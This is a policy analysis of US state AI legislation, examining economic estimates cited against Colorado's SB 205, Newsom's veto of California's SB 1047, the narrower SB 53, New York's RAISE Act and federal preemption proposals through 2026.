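Young and colleagues studied SB 205 for the Common Sense Institute (CSI), a Colorado research group that promotes free enterprise. SB 205 required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Businesses that used these systems also had to assess the systems' effects every year, tell people when AI was involved in a decision and let them appeal.

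Young and colleagues used software from REMI, a company that sells economic models. The user enters an initial change, such as higher business costs, and the software calculates how it spreads through prices, investment and employment. The result depends heavily on that first number. The study's estimates for Colorado in 2030 vary enormously with the assumption behind them:

| Assumed effect of SB 205 | Fewer jobs in 2030 | Lost GDP in 2030 |
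|---|---|---|
| Venture capital growth falls by 17% | 328 | $61 million |
| Venture capital growth falls by 39.6% | 764 | $143 million |
| Employers' personnel costs rise by about $99 million | 1,480 | $171 million |
| The technology sector's contribution to growth falls by about 40% | 30,359 | $5.5 billion |
| Production costs rise by 1% in six industries | Roughly 40,000 | Over $4 billion |

Crenshaw and Richards presented the highest job figure as CSI's forecast for SB 205, together with a loss of $7 billion in output, which counts total sales and is therefore larger than GDP. But Young and colleagues chose the 1 percent rise in costs rather than calculating it from the law's requirements, partly because they had little data and partly to show that even a small burden could have large effects.

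The US Chamber then used REMI's software to model the effects of applying Colorado's requirements to the whole country. Crenshaw and Richards reported that in one scenario, small businesses' investment in AI slowed by 0.17 percent, with a potential loss of 92,000 jobs. In the other, a 1 percent decline in productivity led to the loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP by 2030.

They did not explain where the 0.17 percent came from. The nearest number in the CSI study is the 17 percent fall in venture capital, which Young and colleagues took from research on the European Union's privacy law. The Chamber may have misplaced a decimal point or used a separate calculation that the article left out.

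Crenshaw and Richards attributed the productivity figure to CSI as a projection, but Young and colleagues had only borrowed it to see what would happen in Colorado if it were true. The figure came from *The $38 Billion Mistake* (Longe, 2025), a policy brief for Florida's James Madison Institute that assumed regulation would make businesses 1 percent less efficient. Young and colleagues also interpreted it as productivity growth that Colorado would miss, not as a decline. In their simulation, employment rose at first, because less productive companies needed more workers, and fell later.

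Longe's results also show how much the estimates depend on the choice of model. He used different software, also assumed that individual workers would become less productive, and estimated that Florida would lose nearly 2 percent of its economic output. The US Chamber estimated a loss of $53.7 billion, which is less than 0.2 percent of a national economy of roughly $30 trillion. The two estimates share an assumption about business efficiency, but Longe's loss is about ten times larger relative to the economy.

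Even with better inputs, the Chamber's national estimate would not have measured the cost of a patchwork. It applied Colorado's rules to every state, so the estimated cost would have been the same if Congress had made Colorado's law the national standard. To isolate the cost of inconsistency, the Chamber would have had to compare fifty different laws with one equally strict law. Part of Colorado's predicted loss also came from businesses moving to other states, which they would have no reason to do if every state had the same rules. Crenshaw and Richards did not explain whether the national estimate allowed for this.

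The CSI study mostly left out effects on consumers, so its totals include no benefit for someone who gets a job or a loan because a company found and fixed a biased system. None of its figures apply to SB 1047 either, because Colorado's law covered ordinary employers, banks and hospitals, while California's bill covered only the few developers of the largest models.

### The small-business figures

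Crenshaw and Richards also relied on a survey of small businesses, which they did not name. In it, 65 percent of businesses worried about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws. If faced with rules like those in Colorado and California, a third would reduce their use of AI, and another fifth would be less likely to use it at all. Of those that already used AI, 82 percent had added workers in the past year.

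The survey is decent evidence that owners were worried, but weak evidence of what they would do. People are often bad at predicting how they will react to unfamiliar laws, and Colorado exempted many businesses with fewer than 50 employees from its most demanding paperwork. The hiring figure doesn't establish that AI created the jobs, since growing companies may be more likely to buy new software.

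The most concrete figure in the article was the cost to a small business in California of complying with the state's new privacy and cybersecurity requirements and its rules on automated decisions, which it put at nearly $16,000 a year. Crenshaw and Richards suggested that the 29.2 million small businesses outside California would also face significant costs "just to operate in all markets", and gave the example of a local coffee shop that wants to expand across state lines. But many small businesses never sell to Californians, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) pointed out in *A view from DC* that the rules on automated decisions apply only to businesses that the state's privacy law covers.

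### Colorado replaces its law

Colorado's SB 205 never took effect. Legislators first postponed it from February to June 2026. On 9 April, xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case against the state two weeks later, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

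Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and focuses on transparency and consumers' rights. The new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

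The repeal supports the US Chamber's view that SB 205 required too much of businesses, since even the bill's sponsor agreed to narrow it. It also means nobody can check the forecasts for 2030 against what happens.

Estimates of the harm from Colorado's SB 205 are still cited, even though the law is gone. *Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), a Colorado Sun opinion article republished by the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, warned that the law had put $5.5 billion and 30,000 jobs at risk, figures that match the CSI study's worst case for the technology sector. The article also cited a report in which the state chamber's foundation said the law's passage had helped drive technology companies away. A law can deter investment before it takes effect, but the foundation belongs to one side of the dispute.

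### The rules Crenshaw supports

Crenshaw accepts some regulation of AI, including some by states. In the November 2025 article, Crenshaw and Richards wanted states to keep enforcing their existing laws on consumer protection, privacy and discrimination. They also supported narrow new laws such as the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which targets exploitative deepfake images. They opposed broad state AI laws and wanted Congress to create a single national framework, but did not say what that framework should require of companies that develop the most powerful models.

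In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. Crenshaw praised it in a U.S. Chamber of Commerce statement (2025) and called on Congress to make a consistent national policy permanent. By June 2026 there was a bipartisan House proposal to override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

Meanwhile, Crenshaw kept working on existing state rules. In July 2026, he warned Colorado's Department of Law in *Colorado ADMT Comments* (Crenshaw 2026) that the replacement law could still be read more broadly than any comparable law in the world. He asked the department to presume that businesses complied if they already followed California's rules on automated decisions, the European Union's privacy law or NIST's framework for managing AI risks. Eight months earlier, he and Richards had accused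 the same California rules of "functionally breaking" services that Americans depend on. The two positions are compatible if his main aim is uniformity, since one burdensome set of rules is cheaper to follow than two. But his willingness to use California's rules as a benchmark suggests that businesses can tolerate them.

In his October *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, or else a grace period or staggered deadlines. He also asked the state to publish an estimate, in numbers, of what the rules would cost businesses. An estimate based on the actual requirements would be much more informative than the 1 percent assumed in the CSI study.

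The US Chamber made a related argument to New York City's council that month. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, its representative Jeff Tomkowitz (2026) questioned whether the city needed its own AI bills now that the state had passed the RAISE Act, its law on frontier models. He also objected that the city's definitions could cover routine software that does not pose "the same risks as frontier or high-impact AI systems". SB 1047 would not have covered such software, but the US Chamber opposed that bill too.

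## Newsom's veto and the laws that followed

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a day before the deadline. The business groups got the result they wanted, but his reasons matched only some of theirs. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) concentrated on whether cost and computing power are good measures of a model's danger, a question the US Chamber's letter had not raised.

### The veto message and the business arguments

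Newsom warned that a law limited to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. CalChamber had made nearly the same objection to the bill's thresholds.

Newsom shared the worry about innovation, but gave it half a sentence, about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". He did not estimate the loss or mention the small firms central to the US Chamber's case.

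Newsom took a middle position on when to regulate. He called AI "a technology still in its infancy" and wanted any law to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis", a study of how models' capabilities and risks are developing. But he also wanted "severe consequences for bad actors" and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, whereas CalChamber had doubted that the threats were imminent.

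Newsom rejected the argument for leaving AI regulation to the federal government. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He praised the federal AI Safety Institute's work as an example of regulation informed by evidence, but did not treat it as a reason for the state not to act. Fox News reported that he had argued at a Salesforce conference earlier that month that California must lead because the federal government had failed to put safety measures in place.

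Newsom's veto message contains nothing on developers' liability or open-source models, the subjects on which the coalition and the US Chamber had pressed hardest. He may still have found their arguments on these subjects persuasive, since a governor need not list every reason for a veto, but nobody can cite the message as support for them.

Newsom also objected that SB 1047 ignored how people use a model. He said the bill took no account of whether a system worked in "high-risk environments", made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The alliance that included NetChoice had made a related argument when it asked the state to regulate misuse instead of development. The US Chamber's position was more awkward because it had also opposed Colorado's SB 205, which did regulate AI by its use.

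The complaint about basic functions was partly fair, because a developer would have had the same duties whether customers used its model for party invitations or laboratory work. But a general-purpose model can do both, and the developer often can't know at release how customers will use it. The duties also concerned only critical harm, so the bill would not have required anyone to test uses like writing invitations.

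### Size as a measure of danger

There is good evidence that a small model can be dangerous. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of Wiener's next AI safety bill, recounts a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. The system, which was far too small for SB 1047 to cover, produced 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents within six hours.

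In his office's response, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener said the governor was criticising the bill because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He had a point, since any danger from small models is a reason to cover them as well, and the veto left large models without the bill's safeguards too. Wiener also called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill had no empirical basis, and complained that the governor's office had not raised these criticisms while the bill could still be amended.

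The message also overstated the contrast between size and "actual risks." Under SB 1047, size determined which developers had to test their models, and the risks they found determined what they could release. A size threshold is practical for the first step because a company can work out its computing budget before training begins, when it can't yet measure the model's capabilities. The Assembly committee's staff also noted that the most advanced models at any given time are generally those that take the most computing power to train.

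Newsom's objection about adaptability was stronger. As training becomes more efficient, models that a fixed threshold would once have covered fall below it. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the computing threshold but not the cost threshold. A dangerous new model that cost $20 million to train from scratch would have stayed outside the bill whatever the agency did. The legislature could have fixed this with a short amendment.

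### Influences on the decision

Some of the most prominent opponents belonged to Newsom's own party. On 15 August 2024, the day of the main amendments, eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, wrote to ask Newsom for a veto. In the letter, quoted in The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025), they described the bill as "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" at the expense of demonstrable risks such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" in a statement quoted in Hefner's *Newsom vetoes prominent AI Bill taking on developers* (2024).

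Newsom's reasoning was closer to theirs than to the US Chamber's. He contrasted SB 1047 with the bills he had just signed on "specific, known risks". He had signed 17 of them in 30 days, on subjects such as deepfakes and watermarks for AI-generated content, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren praised the veto and repeated the view that any framework for AI risk should use "empirical data". But she also wanted the federal government to handle the issue, and Newsom disagreed with that.

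The New Republic, which is openly hostile to the industry, concluded that the congressional letter "worked". The only evidence for this is that the veto came after the letter. Wiener told the magazine that the letter was "very odd", and that members of Congress had never lobbied against any of his other state bills.

Company lobbying is just as hard to assess. Google and Facebook spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying the state government in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*. That figure covers dozens of policies besides SB 1047 and ends before the August amendments, so it doesn't show what either company spent on the bill. The newspaper also reported that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against a recall attempt. Yet in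 2024 he signed a law restricting "addictive" social media feeds for children, despite opposition from the Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, which had also opposed SB 1047.

Newsom's remarks suggest that he was undecided until late. He recalled standing backstage at the Salesforce conference in mid-September while two AI experts argued over the bill, and going "back and forth" himself. Days before the veto, he described SB 1047 as the kind of bill where "it depends on who the last person on the call was". He may have been partly joking, and he didn't name the caller, but the remark fits with what Pluribus News called a "lobbying blitz" by supporters as well as opponents.

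Neither the message nor these remarks mention the US Chamber. Its letter was one of many requests, and Newsom either ignored or rejected its main arguments about open-source models and federal work. CalChamber's objection to the thresholds is closer to what Newsom said, but he could have heard it from many people.

### Reactions and the working group

CalChamber's president, Jennifer Barrera, thanked Newsom and said SB 1047 would have "stifled AI innovation". In the same statement, CalChamber (2024) offered to help with new rules the following year, but wanted them to follow national standards and rely partly on stronger enforcement of existing law. Wiener called the veto a setback that left companies building the most powerful AI with no binding federal or state restrictions.

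Newsom announced a group of experts to advise on what should replace the bill, led by Fei-Fei Li; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Li's startup had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024) and she had opposed SB 1047, so the bill's supporters had some reason to expect a report that favoured the industry.

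The group's final report, published in June 2025, was more favourable to regulation than that. It recommended that developers disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, and it emphasised independent evaluation. It compared secrecy about AI risks with the tobacco industry's concealment of what it knew about cancer. It agreed with much of Newsom's criticism of thresholds, calling any single measure "inadequate for governance". It also advised against deciding coverage by company size, since small firms, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, can build powerful models.

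### SB 53 compared with SB 1047

Wiener used the group's work to write SB 53, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The enacted text, copied in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), names the law the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped most of what the business groups had objected to.

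| Point | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those whose model took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train | Those whose model took more than 10^26 operations and whose group had revenue above $500 million |
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if an unreasonable risk remained | No prohibition |
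| Full shutdown | Required for copies the developer controlled | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life or physical safety is in imminent danger |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

Under SB 1047, a company could have faced penalties and damages for carelessness that led to a disaster. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish a required document, misleads the public about its risks, doesn't report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. Harm alone is not a violation, although injured people can still sue under other laws. For a model that cost $200 million to train, the cap on a first penalty fell from $20 million to $1 million, though several violations could add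 up to more.

SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the framework. A developer must explain how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them, but decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. This could encourage companies to commit to little, because they can violate only the commitments they make. Publishing the frameworks partly counters this, since journalists, customers and competitors can compare them.

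Mowshowitz, who supported SB 1047, responded to the veto message in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* by arguing that the bill's required safeguards mostly meant having a policy, disclosing it and following it. The new law, SB 53, kept those requirements but removed the duty of care behind them.

SB 53 did little to meet Newsom's objection to regulating models by size. It still uses computing power, adds company revenue as a second measure of size, and applies regardless of whether anyone uses the model in a high-risk setting. It may even be harder to update than SB 1047, because no agency can change the threshold and the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature each year. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed". Newsom accepted these weaknesses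 in a law with lighter duties, so the weight of SB 1047's duties probably mattered more to his veto than his message suggests.

### Business positions on SB 53

In early September 2025, Wiener narrowed SB 53 to address business groups' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. He removed audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections. The committee's analysis of 11 September still listed the Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association as opposed. It listed CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association as "oppose unless amended". The staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes. The US Chamber does not appear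 in the committee's list.

In a joint letter, CalChamber and its two partners repeated their 2024 argument that the law should "focus on model risk, not developer size". The working group's report now supported that argument. But the change they wanted could have brought smaller developers under the law, which fits poorly with the business groups' concern for small firms.

They also returned to the problem of modified models, asking for the bill to state that a developer's obligations end when an unrelated party substantially changes its model. SB 53 has no such clause, but the omission matters much less because SB 53 has nothing like SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care over what other people do with a model.

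Their complaint about penalties was weaker. They objected to "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. But $1 million is the maximum fine, and the amount depends on how severe the violation is.

Anthropic, which had declined to endorse SB 1047 explicitly, supported SB 53. It preferred disclosure to the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates" and argued that most leading developers already published similar frameworks. Those developers can therefore comply with SB 53 at little extra cost, and the law's main effect may be to stop companies from abandoning practices they had adopted voluntarily.

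### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in 2025. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to have a safety framework and report serious incidents, but it gives them only 72 hours to report. The legislature's version set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that lowered the penalties and brought the act closer to California's law. By June 2026, the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, counted Illinois, California and New York as states with a frontier safety law, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

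The US Chamber's October 2026 testimony addressed ten AI measures before the New York City Council and cited the RAISE Act as a reason for the city to hold back. One measure would have required outside validation before a company could sell or deploy an AI system. Tomkowitz, speaking for the Chamber, warned that this could become a system of advance government approval. He also opposed private lawsuits and whistleblower bounties, and wanted the city to set its standards before it began enforcing them.

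The Chamber, which in 2024 had cited federal work as a reason for California not to act, now cited a state law, the RAISE Act, as a reason for a city not to act. Tomkowitz did not object to the act itself, though citing it is not the same as endorsing it. He also expressed general support for protecting employees and contractors who report genuine dangers in good faith. SB 1047 would have protected both groups, while SB 53 protects only certain employees.

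California had already limited local rules through SB 53, which overrides any city or county law adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### Attempts to override state laws

Attempts in Washington to override state AI laws began before SB 53 passed. The Senate rejected one by 99 votes to 1 in the summer of 2025, and an attempt to add a ten-year ban on such laws to a defence bill also failed.

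President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) covers these moves and the response of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which argues that neither a president nor the commission has the power to override state law. None of the measures was a statute, and by late November no court had settled the question.

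On 4 June 2026, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a much more detailed proposal, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but let states regulate the models' use. It borrowed heavily from SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold, the published frameworks and the definition of catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. Its penalties, at up to $1 million a day, were potentially much higher than SB 53's. Trahan's office described the three states' frontier laws as "federalized", and state attorneys general could still have enforced the standards. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would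 turn the existing minimum into a maximum.

On 23 July the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the draft. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that it would require audits as well as transparency reports. Its sponsors wanted uniform rules to avoid a patchwork, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, the bill would prevent states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. A new version of SB 1047 would therefore lose its audits and incident reports, but its duty of reasonable care and its shutdown rule might survive because they don't clearly fall under any of these areas.

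On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead. States could keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does, and the federal law would override only weaker ones. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so this version may have a better chance there than the earlier drafts. But it would not give Crenshaw and Richards the single national standard they want. Developers would still have to satisfy the strictest state, and California could pass another bill like SB 1047.
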